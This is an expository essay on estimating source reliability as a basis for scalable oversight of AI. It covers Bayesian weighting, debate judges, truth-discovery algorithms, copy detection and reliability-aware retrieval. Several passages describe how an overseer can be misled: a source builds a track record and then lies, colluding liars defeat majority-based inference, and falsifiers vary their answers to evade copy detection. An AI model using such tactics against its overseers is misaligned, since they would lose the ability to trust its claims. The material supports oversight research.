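# Source reliability estimation as a foundation for scalable oversight

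## Why an overseer needs to know how reliable its sources are

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot check the answers unaided. These can be ordinary tasks, such as a long derivation, an audit of a large codebase, or a summary of two hundred medical trials. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that a person or another model rates as good. The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the problem as rewarding the right behaviour in a system whose work people cannot efficiently judge. The overseer, or judge, is the person or model that decides which answer to accept.

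Debate and consultancy are two common methods in scalable oversight. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer the experimenters assigned it, and the judge questions the model. Consultancy began as a baseline for debate, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that it has the same structure as an everyday situation in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

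In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on early debate experiments, Bowman asks that the judge be able to check whatever evidence the debaters present. In those experiments, the debaters had read a long story and the judge saw only the excerpts they chose to quote. The story settled the question, so a genuine excerpt was good evidence. Most questions have no such text to settle them. Documents contradict one another, some are mistaken, and a few may be deliberately misleading, so a genuine quotation proves only that the document contains those words.

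### The basic terms

A source is anything that makes claims the overseer may use, such as an outlet, a document, an expert, a forecaster, or an AI system. A debater is a source, and so is each document it quotes. Reliability is the probability that a source's claims of a given kind are true. The kind of claim matters because a chemist who is excellent on reaction yields may be unreliable on patent law. A track record compares a source's past claims with what turned out to be true. An adversarial source chooses what to say, and when to be accurate, in order to mislead.

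Provenance is where a claim came from, including who first made it and who only repeated it. *PROV-DM*, published by the web's main standards body, W3C, defines the term more broadly as information about everything and everyone involved in producing a piece of data, and lists assessing reliability as one use of that information.

People often confuse three questions: whether a source is usually right, whether a particular claim is right, and whether the source's errors are unrelated to those of other sources once the truth is known. A source's usual accuracy doesn't settle whether a particular claim is right, since good newspapers sometimes print false stories and rumour sites sometimes print true ones. Ten good newspapers can also carry the same false story from a single news agency. Knowing how accurate each paper is would not stop a reader from mistakenly counting them as ten separate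 confirmations.

### How far a claim should move the overseer

Bayes' rule gives the size of the step. In odds form, for a yes-or-no question, it reads

$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{no})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the answer is yes than if it is no. Suppose a source gives the right answer with probability *r*, whichever answer that is. A yes from this source multiplies the odds by *r*/(1−*r*), and a no divides them by the same amount. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) uses the logarithm of this ratio, which is convenient because the logarithms for independent reports add.

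Suppose an overseer starts at even odds on whether a program contains a security flaw. One reviewer, who is right 80% of the time, says yes. Three others, each right 70% of the time, say no. The yes multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each independent no multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. If the three are independent, the odds are 4 × (3/7)³, about 0.31, and the probability of a flaw is about 0.24. If all three copied one report, their answers count as a single no, so the odds are 4 × 3/7, about 1.71, and the probability is about 0.63.

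A head count gives no by three to one in both cases, but the overseer's verdict changes depending on whether the three matching answers were independent or copied, even though each reviewer's accuracy stays the same. The overseer does not need to be certain about the copying. If it considers copying as likely as not before seeing the answers, it should then put the probability of yes at about 0.56. That is nearer the copied figure than the independent one, because three identical answers are themselves evidence of copying. An initial suspicion of roughly one in three is enough to make yes and no equally likely.

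The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proves in *Experts* that when a novice hears a second expert agree with a first, the agreement should count only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A disciple who echoes a guru every time therefore adds no evidence, and neither does someone who echoes the guru 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, build the same principle into their definition of correct updating for language models, under which a report that only relays existing evidence must not change the odds.

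The formula also shows that a source that is usually right can still probably be wrong about a particular claim. If a source that is right on 95% of questions asserts something that had a 1% chance of being true before the assertion, the odds that the claim is true rise from 1/99 to 19/99, so it is still about 84% likely to be false.

The cleanest way to estimate *r* is from the source's track record. Huang and colleagues start by treating every reliability from zero to one as equally likely, then update on the source's past answers. If the source has given *c* right answers and *w* wrong ones, its next claim multiplies the odds by (*c*+1)/(*w*+1). With eight right and two wrong, that factor is 3; with eighty right and twenty wrong, it is nearly 3.9. The success rate is the same, but the shorter record provides less evidence about the source's reliability.

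Estimating a source's reliability is much harder without past outcomes. One alternative is to trust a source more when its claims fit what one already believes and less when they do not. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) simulated two well-known models of this strategy. Each simulated agent began with mild trust in one source, heard ten reports from it on one hypothesis, and revised its view of both the hypothesis and the source as it went. When the agents began with no opinion on the hypothesis, they did hardly better than an agent whose trust never changed. They failed outright when the source lied consistently, because they could see only that its reports agreed with each other. Truth-discovery algorithms have more evidence to use because they compare many sources over many questions.

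A single number per source is also a simplification. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) describes the Merrill Lynch analyst Henry Blodget, who during the technology bubble never gave an internet stock either of the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale. If an analyst would say "buy" whatever the facts, the word has a likelihood ratio of one, no matter how many of the stocks go up. Kawada and Kellis make the related point that one trust score per source is enough only if the source spreads its errors evenly over the alternatives. Suppose a calculator is right 90% of the time and reports 137. If its errors fall evenly on a hundred other numbers, the report favours 137 over any one rival by 900 to 1. If half its errors come from adding ten to the true answer, the report favours 137 over 127 by only 18 to 1.

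### Sources that choose when to lie

On yes-or-no questions, a source known to be right 20% of the time is exactly as informative as one right 80% of the time, because the overseer can reverse its answers. A yes from it multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, and a no multiplies them by four. Only a source that is right 50% of the time is useless, because its answers have no connection with the truth. Merdes and colleagues call this source a randomiser, and distinguish it from the "anti-reliable" source that is usually wrong.

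Reversing the answers of a source that is usually wrong depends on having only two possible answers. With four options and evenly spread errors, a source that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer it names, against each alternative, by 12. A source that is right 20% of the time multiplies those odds by 3/4, which is very little evidence, because learning that one option is probably wrong still leaves three others.

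The trick also depends on the source lying at a steady rate, which an adversary has no reason to do. Crawford illustrates this with an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by the easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming lights campfires along Huarong Road and waits there in ambush. Cao Cao expects a lie, so he takes the fires to mean that the road is clear, and Kongming catches him. The fires truthfully signalled Kongming's position, and Cao Cao misread them because he assumed that an opponent who was choosing his messages would lie consistently.

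Suppose a sender and a receiver have opposed interests, and the sender can send any message without penalty. If the messages carried information, the receiver could use it to do better, which would leave the sender worse off. The sender would therefore do better to send messages that carry none, so in equilibrium the receiver ignores them. Crawford adds that real deception often succeeds even in games of pure conflict, where game theory predicts that receivers ignore all messages. Equilibrium is therefore a poor guide to how people behave, but a better guide to how far an overseer can safely rely on a hostile source's unsupported claims.

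A good track record can also mislead an overseer. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other builds a reputation by providing accurate and useful information, and in some situations can then gain by using that reputation to deceive. Under the formula from Huang and colleagues, when a source with 99 right answers and no wrong ones makes its next claim, the overseer's odds that the claim is true are multiplied by 100. If the source has waited until that claim to lie, an overseer who began at even odds will be 99% sure of a falsehood.

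A small benchmark in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested ways for an AI agent to keep its memory correct when statements conflict. The sign of reliability was how confidently each statement was worded. When the confident statements were true and the hedged ones false, weighting by confidence gave the right answer every time. When the truth was hedged and the falsehood was stated confidently, the same method was never right, while taking the most frequent claim was right half the time. Weighting by a reliability signal can therefore be worse than not weighting at all if an adversary controls the signal.

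### The case for calling it a foundation

In scalable oversight, by definition, the overseer cannot check the answer. Bowman describes a set of questions designed to have this property. People with doctoral-level training in biology, chemistry or physics wrote them, and scientists from other fields find them hard even with tens of minutes and access to Google. Bowman wanted such questions because careful, well-resourced judges would still have to rely on the debaters.

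An overseer in this position must work from claims and evidence that others supply. Goldman's analysis suggests that even a debate judge, whose task is to weigh arguments, will usually have to estimate how reliable the debaters are. A listener can accept a conclusion directly by having grounds for each premise and seeing that the premises support it. Novices can seldom do this, because most of the premises belong to the expertise they lack. They can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, and infer that the first knows more. This inference is itself an estimate of reliability, and Goldman warns that it can easily be wrong, since coaching also produces quick and polished answers.

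An overseer's sources differ in reliability, and some are hostile. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. That difference could have arisen without anyone lying. Debate includes hostile sources by design, because if the two answers cannot both be right, at least one debater is defending a false answer and choosing evidence to support it.

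Over many questions, an overseer's verdicts can be only as good as its judgments of how much to trust each source. UK AISI's sketch of a safety argument based on debate makes a similar assumption, called "good human input", that human judgments, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. The argument depends heavily on this assumption because debate trains models to win before a particular judge. If that judge overrates some class of document, training would teach the debaters to cite it. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn (2024) judged high accuracy hard to reach in practice even when the person at the end of a debate has only a simple claim to evaluate. Dunn proposed that models cite several reliable sources and that the evaluator consult another.

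Good weighting of sources is therefore necessary for oversight but not sufficient, since no weighting will help an overseer whose sources all lack the relevant information.

### The case for judging content and outcomes instead

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the overseer must rely on others' word. A valid proof is valid whoever wrote it, and a repair that gets the engine running has worked whatever the mechanic's reputation. Hahn, Harris and Corner observe in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments leave out source reliability, which they regard as a gap. On the rival view, this is roughly the right priority, because an overseer should first examine the content and run the experiment, and ask about the source only when those fail.

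Zhang and colleagues make this view precise. A person reviews a model's claim through a series of small checks and accepts it once enough of them have passed. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. The probability of ever accepting a false claim then stays below a chosen level whatever strategy the model adopts, and calculating this limit doesn't require knowing the model's record or motives. In their example, a conference organiser tests a schedule by checking randomly chosen requirements against fixed records of speakers and rooms.

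The guarantee is real, but it is weaker when a schedule has few errors. A schedule that breaks a tenth of its requirements passes 29 random checks a little under 5% of the time, while one that breaks a single requirement out of 500 passes about 94% of the time. More checks would help, but the organiser can make mistakes in checking. If the organiser gets one check in a hundred wrong, and any failed check means rejection, a perfect schedule passes all 29 only about 75% of the time. The checks also depend on a correct list of rooms, a source whose reliability the organiser has taken for granted.

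Content-first oversight has a further difficulty when the overseer is a language model, because a model that can check content does not necessarily act on the check. Kawada and Kellis gave models proposed answers to logic problems. The models correctly rejected wrong answers when asked to check them, but then adopted those same answers 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

The weaknesses of track records give the rival view some support. In *Track Records*, Alice Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating the bias of a coin, in which everyone could see how accurate everyone else's past predictions had been. When the scientists let those with the best records influence their beliefs, the community became less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts than when each scientist used only their own data. The scientists had settled too early on the opinions of a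 few people who were ahead at the time, so their beliefs were no longer independent.

Still, the two views are closer than they look, because a track record is made of outcomes. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can say today whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. An astronomer who has made many such predictions correctly deserves some trust about eclipses that haven't happened yet. So the rival view is right that estimates of reliability rest on outcomes and checks, and "foundation" is too strong a word if it suggests otherwise. But while an overseer who could follow the astronomy would use past eclipses to test the theory itself, one who cannot follow it can trust the open predictions only because they come from the same astronomer as the ones that came true. That reason holds only as long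 as the astronomer cannot tell, or does not care, which predictions anyone will check.

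## Truth-discovery algorithms and what they can infer from disagreement

An overseer often lacks the outcomes it needs to compute a source's track record. It may still have many claims from many sources, including claims that contradict one another. Truth-discovery algorithms use those contradictions to jointly estimate the true answers and each source's reliability, without an answer key. Database researchers developed many of these algorithms to merge conflicting data from the web, and statisticians and crowdsourcing researchers developed similar methods to combine the judgments of people of unequal skill.

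The principle is circular. In Li, Gao and colleagues' *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), a source earns a high reliability by often providing true information, and information is probably true if reliable sources support it. Since the algorithm knows neither at the start, it guesses one, computes the other, and goes round again:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the most weight behind it.
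3. Score each source by how often it agrees with the chosen answers.
4. Turn the scores into new weights and return to step 2, until the answers stop changing.

### How much a vote should count

Bayes' rule supplies the weights for step 4. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, the starting odds are even, and the sources are independent. A yes from a source with accuracy *a* then multiplies the odds by *a*/(1−*a*), a no divides them by it, and in logarithms the votes simply add:

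$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=\sum_{s\text{ says yes}}\ln\frac{a_s}{1-a_s}\;-\sum_{s\text{ says no}}\ln\frac{a_s}{1-a_s}$$

The right weight for a vote from a source with accuracy *a* is ln(*a*/(1−*a*)). A source with accuracy 0.9 gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. A source with accuracy 0.6 gets ln 1.5, or 0.41, and five of them together get 2.03. If the more accurate source says yes and the other five say no, the probability that yes is correct is about 54%. A sixth source with accuracy 0.6 that also said no would reverse the verdict. The weight is zero at an accuracy of 0.5 and negative below it, so a vote from a source that is usually wrong counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

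When a question has several possible wrong answers, agreement between independent sources counts for more, because they seldom choose the same wrong answer. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, derive the weight ln(*na*/(1−*a*)) for a source with accuracy *a* on a question with *n* equally likely wrong answers. With ten wrong answers, a source with accuracy 0.9 gets a weight of 4.50 and a source with accuracy 0.6 gets 2.71, so two agreeing sources at 0.6 outweigh one at 0.9.

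### Two rounds by hand

In the table below, five sources answer six yes-or-no questions. A source with *c* right answers and *w* wrong ones gets a weight equal to the logarithm of (*c*+1)/(*w*+1). Huang and colleagues use this same factor, and it keeps the weight finite when a source has a perfect score.

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Round 1 score | Weight | Round 2 score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
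| A | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | 5/6 | 1.10 | 6/6 | 1.95 |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | 5/6 | 1.10 | 6/6 | 1.95 |
| C | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 4/6 | 0.51 | 3/6 | 0 |
| D | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | 4/6 | 0.51 | 3/6 | 0 |
| E | no | no | yes | no | no | no | 4/6 | 0.51 | 3/6 | 0 |
| *Chosen, round 1* | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | | | | |
| *Chosen, round 2* | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | | | | |

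In the first round every vote counts equally, so "no" wins question 6 by three to two. A and B agree with the majority on the other five questions, while C, D and E each dissent twice. The second round gives more weight to those who agreed with the majority more often. A and B now have a combined weight of 2.20 on question 6, against 1.53 for the other three, so the answer changes to "yes". This gives A and B a perfect score and lowers the others to 50%, the same as chance, and a third round changes nothing further.

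The result depends on A and B being independent. They give identical answers throughout, and B could be reprinting A. Without B's vote in the second round, A's 1.10 would be less than the 1.53 for "no", and the answer to question 6 would not change.

### Three versions of the loop

The oldest of these methods comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Its model gives each observer a table of error rates, where *e*(*k*,*c*) is the probability that the observer records *k* when the true answer is *c*. It also gives each true answer a base rate *p*(*c*). The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

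The expectation step holds the error rates fixed and computes how probable each true answer is for each patient, multiplying the base rate by the probability of what every observer *w* recorded:

$$P(c\mid\text{records})\;\propto\;p(c)\prod_w e_w(k_w,c)$$

The maximisation step holds those probabilities fixed and re-estimates the base rates and error rates using fractional scores. If a patient is 70% likely to have a symptom, an observer who recorded it gets 0.7 of a correct answer and 0.3 of an incorrect one. Scoring against the majority, as in the table above, would give the observer a full point, and so would treat a 51% guess as a certainty.

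A full table of error rates can represent a source that, like the analyst Henry Blodget, favours certain answers, but it requires estimating more numbers. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) counts *L*(*L*−1) per source for *L* possible answers, which is 20 for a five-point scale, and warns that the model often overfits small data sets. The simplest variant uses one number per source. All variants assume that the sources' answers are independent given the truth, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls a simplified version of reality that has proved very useful.

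TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues published in 2008 to resolve conflicts between websites, weights sources differently. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) describes its steps. A source's trust *T* is the average confidence of the values it provides. A value is wrong only if all the sources supporting it are wrong, so the algorithm multiplies 1−*T* across them, which amounts to giving each source a weight of −ln(1−*T*). It then adds some support from similar values and applies a damping factor in case the sources depend on one another.

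This calculation ignores the sources that claimed something else, which can change the result. If one source with accuracy 0.9 disagrees with five sources with accuracy 0.6 on a yes-or-no question, TruthFinder scores the first answer 2.30 and the second 4.58, so it chooses the second, while Bayes' rule favors the first. TruthFinder also gives a positive weight of 0.69 to a source that answers by tossing a coin. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava found that a version of TruthFinder estimated the average accuracy of 46 online bookstores at 0.91, when a check of book covers put it at 0.54.

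Li and colleagues also describe a family of methods that choose the truths and the weights together to make one sum as small as possible:

$$\min_{\{w_s\},\{v_o^*\}}\;\sum_o\sum_s w_s\,d(v_o^s,v_o^*)$$

Here *v* with the superscript *s* is what source *s* claims about object *o*, the starred *v* is the estimated truth, and *d* measures the distance between them. The weights need a constraint, since otherwise setting them all to zero would minimize the sum. A source that is often far from the estimated truths adds a lot to the sum, so the solution gives it a low weight. A practical advantage of this method is that *d* can suit the type of data. For names, it can be 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. For numbers, it can be the squared difference, which makes the estimated truth a weighted average. If sources put Mount Everest at 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet, giving a reliable source more weight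 moves the estimate towards its figure, even if most sources disagree with it.

### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

On yes-or-no questions, none of these methods can tell from the claims alone whether the majority is honest. Take the model with one accuracy *a* per source. The probability of a whole table of claims is a product with one factor per claim: *a* if the claim matches the truth, and 1−*a* if it doesn't. Now replace every truth with its opposite, and every accuracy *a* with 1−*a*. A claim that matched the truth no longer does, so its factor is one minus the new accuracy, which is 1−(1−*a*), or *a* again. A claim that did not match now does, and its factor is still 1−*a*. Every factor is unchanged, so for any table *x*, truths *z* and accuracies *a*,

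$$P(x\mid z,a)=P(x\mid 1-z,\,1-a)$$

Adding more claims does not help, because the equality holds for a table of any size. In the worked example, A and B could equally be right about everything or wrong about everything, while C, D and E guess. If the loop started with negative weights for A and B, it would settle on the opposite answer to all six questions.

If two independent sources have accuracies *a* and *b*, their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate is (2*a*−1)(2*b*−1). Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The differences are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two differences that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2*a*−1)² = 0.64, so A is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% or 20% for B, and 60% or 40% for C. Three independent sources are therefore enough to learn how informative each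 one is and which of them are on the same side, but their claims alone cannot establish which side is honest.

The overseer has to add something beyond the sources' answers, such as a few questions with known answers or an assumption about the sources. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions for the one-number Dawid-Skene model: accuracy is at least 50% for every source, for the sources on average, or for one particular source. The other methods make similar assumptions, sometimes without stating them.

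| Method | What decides between the two mirror-image solutions |
|---|---|
| Loop with equal starting weights | The first majority vote is mostly right |
| Dawid-Skene, one number per source | Accuracy of at least a half: for all sources, on average, or for one known source |
| TruthFinder | Sources are mostly honest, and no vote has a negative weight |
| Weighted loss | Usually equal starting weights, and so the first majority |
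| Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava | An independent source gives the true value more often than any particular false one |

*Snorkel* (2017), a system that builds training data from many imperfect labelling rules, shows how much the assumption matters. If the rules are independent, always answer, and are right 60% of the time on average, the error rate of a majority vote is at most e^(−0.02*n*) for *n* rules. About 230 such rules guarantee an error rate of at most 1%. If the average accuracy were 40%, a majority vote of the same number of rules would be wrong at least 99% of the time.

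Truth discovery can tolerate less reliable sources when questions have many possible answers. The last assumption in the table is then weak, since with a hundred possible false values, a source that is right 2% of the time still satisfies it. Honest sources agree on the true answer while uncoordinated liars give different false ones, so the largest cluster can be right even if most sources are lying. Collusion removes this advantage. If the liars agree on one false answer to each question, the claims fit equally well when an observer treats those answers as true and the liars as the honest group.

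### Detecting copies from shared errors

Copying gives one source extra votes. An iterative algorithm that ignores copying amplifies the effect, because the copies agree with one another, win votes, and are given higher weights as a result. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava treat shared mistakes as evidence of copying, since two good sources will often arrive independently at the same true value but seldom at the same false one.

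Their test compares how probable each observation is if one source copies the other and if neither does. Let ε be the error rate, *n* the number of possible false values, and *c* the share of values that a copier copies. The odds that the two sources are linked are multiplied by

- *c*/(1−ε) + (1−*c*) for each true value they share,
- *cn*/ε + (1−*c*) for each false value they share,
- 1−*c* for each value on which they differ.

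With the settings from their bookstore experiment (ε = 0.2, *n* = 100, *c* = 0.8), these factors are 1.2, about 400, and 0.2. If the overseer initially puts the chance that two stores are linked at 20%, a single shared error raises it to 99%. On questions with only one possible wrong answer, the factor for a shared error falls from 400 to about 4, so copying is much harder to detect. Li and colleagues add that the principle fails when a source copies from a good one, because there are few errors to share.

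The algorithm discounts a suspected copy instead of discarding it. If three sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being linked, their votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46, or 2.14 in total. The algorithm detects copying from shared errors, but recognising those errors requires knowing which values are false, which in turn depends on knowing who copied. It therefore re-estimates copying, accuracy and truth in every round. It has to account for copying starting in the first round, because otherwise a much-copied source wins the first vote and the algorithm mistakes the errors it shares with its copiers for true values.

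Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 books, using the covers of 100 books as an answer key. Simple voting found the right authors for 71% of the books. Weighting stores by accuracy alone raised this to 79%, detecting copies alone to 83%, and doing both to 87%. Allowing for similar spellings and partial matches brought it to 89%, while TruthFinder reached 83%. A vote among the ten stores that others copied most was right only 58% of the time.

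The same paper simulated an attack in which a group of falsifiers tried to establish a false value against 25 other sources, only five of them independent. When the falsifiers copied everything from one source, even 1,000 of them failed to establish a single false value. When each copied only half its values and filled in the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough when the source they copied was perfectly accurate on everything else and they copied 80% of its values. Copy detection therefore defends well against careless duplication, but falsifiers who vary their other answers look independent. Being accurate on everything else is the credibility-building strategy from Sobel's model, and here the algorithm assigns the credibility. The algorithm did limit this strategy, since establishing five false values in the same way took more than 700 falsifiers.

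### Knowledge-Based Trust

The largest test of the idea came from Google. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) started from 2.8 billion facts that 16 extraction programs had collected from more than two billion webpages. Each fact consisted of a subject, a property and a value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).

The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did. If a program misreads "USA" as "Kenya", an ordinary iterative algorithm will count the error against the page. The Google model therefore estimates separately whether a page states a fact and whether the fact is true. When several generally accurate programs find "USA" on a page and an inaccurate one finds "Kenya", the model attributes the error to the inaccurate program. More than a billion pages yielded only one fact each, so the system could pool pages from the same site until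 there was enough data to estimate reliability.

The system could score about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, on each of which it had found at least five facts. There was no answer key for website reliability, so the researchers checked ten facts from each of 100 sites that scored above 0.9. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial. For example, a site about Hindi films mostly yields the fact that the films are in Hindi. A high score based on such facts is weak evidence that the site is reliable on anything difficult.

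Knowledge-Based Trust scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from zero to one. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust.

To break the symmetry, the system either gave every source a starting accuracy of 0.8 or set the starting accuracies from Freebase, a large public database of facts. Starting the older model from Freebase reduced its average squared error from 0.131 to 0.063, while separating extraction errors from page errors reduced it only to 0.105. Doing both reduced it to 0.054. Freebase also supplied much of the answer key, so some of the gain from using it may come from the overlap. The system did not look for copying between sites, because the available methods could not yet handle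 billions of sources.

### How the algorithms compare

Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille rewrote twelve algorithms in a common framework and ran them on five real data sets and 9,120 synthetic ones. A different algorithm had the highest precision, the share of values marked true that really were true, on each real data set. Berti-Équille was also an author of the copying method.

| Data set | Best algorithm | Its precision | Majority vote |
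|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | MLE | 100% | 98.0% |
| Flight times and gates | Accu | 91.1% | 82.1% |
| Weather | TruthFinder | 64.4% | 63.1% |
| City populations | AccuNoDep | 85.4% | 82.1% |
| Biographies | 2-Estimates | 70.9% | 70.7% |

Accu is the 2009 method that estimates source accuracy and detects copying, and AccuNoDep is the same method without copy detection. MLE is a maximum-likelihood method for yes-or-no reports, and 2-Estimates counts a claim for one value as a vote against the others. MLE's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the method needed a reformatted version of the book data, and its other scores imply that the answer key for that version marked no claims as false, so MLE had none to reject.

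The best algorithm beat majority voting by about three percentage points on average, but to get that gain an overseer would have had to know in advance which algorithm to pick. Accu gained nine points on flights but lost almost eleven on weather, where it fell to 52.3%. Two other algorithms were unstable even on the same data. The average precision of 3-Estimates on the book data ranged from 92% to 96% at one setting, and the Latent Truth Model needed more than 100 runs to give a steady average.

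On the synthetic data, the choice of algorithm mattered little when 80% of the sources always told the truth, because nearly every algorithm came close to perfect precision. When 80% always gave false answers and each question had only a few different answers, most algorithms had 10% to 40% precision, which is worse than guessing. Precision was higher when there were more distinct answers, as expected from the argument about scattered lies. SimpleLCA, which estimates one honesty probability per source, did best in most of these pessimistic cases. Every algorithm failed when reliability was spread very unevenly across the sources, from one that always lied to one that never did.

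The rankings on real data rely on answer keys that covered only 8% of the books and less than 0.1% of the biographies. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) later tested answer keys of different sizes on synthetic data and showed that sparse keys bias such comparisons. The algorithms do well when most sources are good and badly when most are not. This broad finding is more reliable than the rankings because the synthetic tests behind it had complete answer keys.

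### Reliability-Aware RAG

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. Ordinary systems choose documents by relevance, regardless of who wrote them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adds the truth-discovery loop to RAG in a system called Reliability-Aware RAG.

The system first prepares a set of fact-checking questions. For each question, it retrieves documents from one source at a time, and a language model answers from that source alone or replies "I don't know". A second model groups answers that mean the same thing. The system starts with equal weights for all sources, takes a weighted vote on each question, and estimates each source's reliability *w* as the share of its answers that match the winning answer, excluding "I don't know" replies. It then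 sets each source's weight to *Nw*−1, where *N* is the number of sources, and repeats the vote and the estimate. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1 and a reliability of 0.1 gives −0.1. The weight is zero when reliability is one in nine, as the log-odds weight would be for a question with nine possible answers.

When a language model reads the documents, a source can get credit for an answer it did not supply, which was not a problem with the bookstores. In one test, the model gave the correct answer 26% of the time even when the documents were irrelevant, presumably from its own training. A filter that replaces the answer with "I don't know" unless the documents support it reduced that figure to 4%.

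To answer a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable and stops once it finds four with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model processed by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

To test the system, Hwang and colleagues took questions from three public collections and had GPT-4o-mini write nine wrong answers to each, with supporting documents. They built nine artificial sources, each of which covered a question 60% of the time. Good sources were right 90% of the time and adversarial ones 10%. The system used 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 to test the result. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, with the small model Llama3-8B:

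| Adversarial sources out of nine | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2% | 50.3% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| Majority vote | 74.0% | 68.6% | 55.7% | 32.7% |
| Reliability-Aware RAG | 73.7% | 71.7% | 67.2% | 55.8% |
| Weighted vote with true reliabilities | 74.5% | 71.9% | 67.0% | 55.8% |

Even with seven adversaries, the system did as well as one given every source's true reliability. This is consistent with the symmetry limit because each adversary chose independently among the nine wrong answers. With seven adversaries and two good sources, the true answer receives an average of 1.5 votes per question and each wrong answer about 0.43, so the truth is still the most common answer even though most sources are lying. If the seven had agreed on one wrong answer per question, it would have received about 3.8 votes, and the loop would have started by giving the liars more weight.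 The experiment therefore shows that the loop can handle a majority of uncoordinated liars, but it did not test collusion.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news account on X, checking each claim against 20 results from Google News. The estimates for the politicians were 0.18 and 0.54, compared with 0.17 and 0.61 based on verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The estimate for the news account was 0.66, compared with 0.74 from a manual check. News searches may well return articles that debunk the claims being checked, which would make the task easier, and the researchers expect more difficulty on specialised topics with few other sources. They also note that the estimates need periodic updating, because if someone hacks a reliable account and starts posting falsehoods, the account keeps its old weight until the next update.

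## Weighting forecasters by their scored record

Truth-discovery algorithms have to estimate the right answers before they can score anyone. An overseer can skip this step with forecasts, because the outcome, such as whether a hurricane hit Miami, is known by a set date. The overseer can then compare each forecaster's record with what happened, and a majority of liars cannot alter that record. Forecasters also say how sure they are, so a good scoring method must score a forecast of 51% differently from one of 99%.

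### Scoring a probability

One natural scheme gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis on forming beliefs under practical limits, shows that this rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks tomorrow is 70% likely to be sunny, 20% cloudy and 10% rainy can expect a score of 0.54 by reporting those probabilities. Reporting that sun is certain raises the expected score to 0.70.

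A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they really believe. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *x*. The expected penalty on that question is

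$$q(1-x)^2+(1-q)x^2=(x-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

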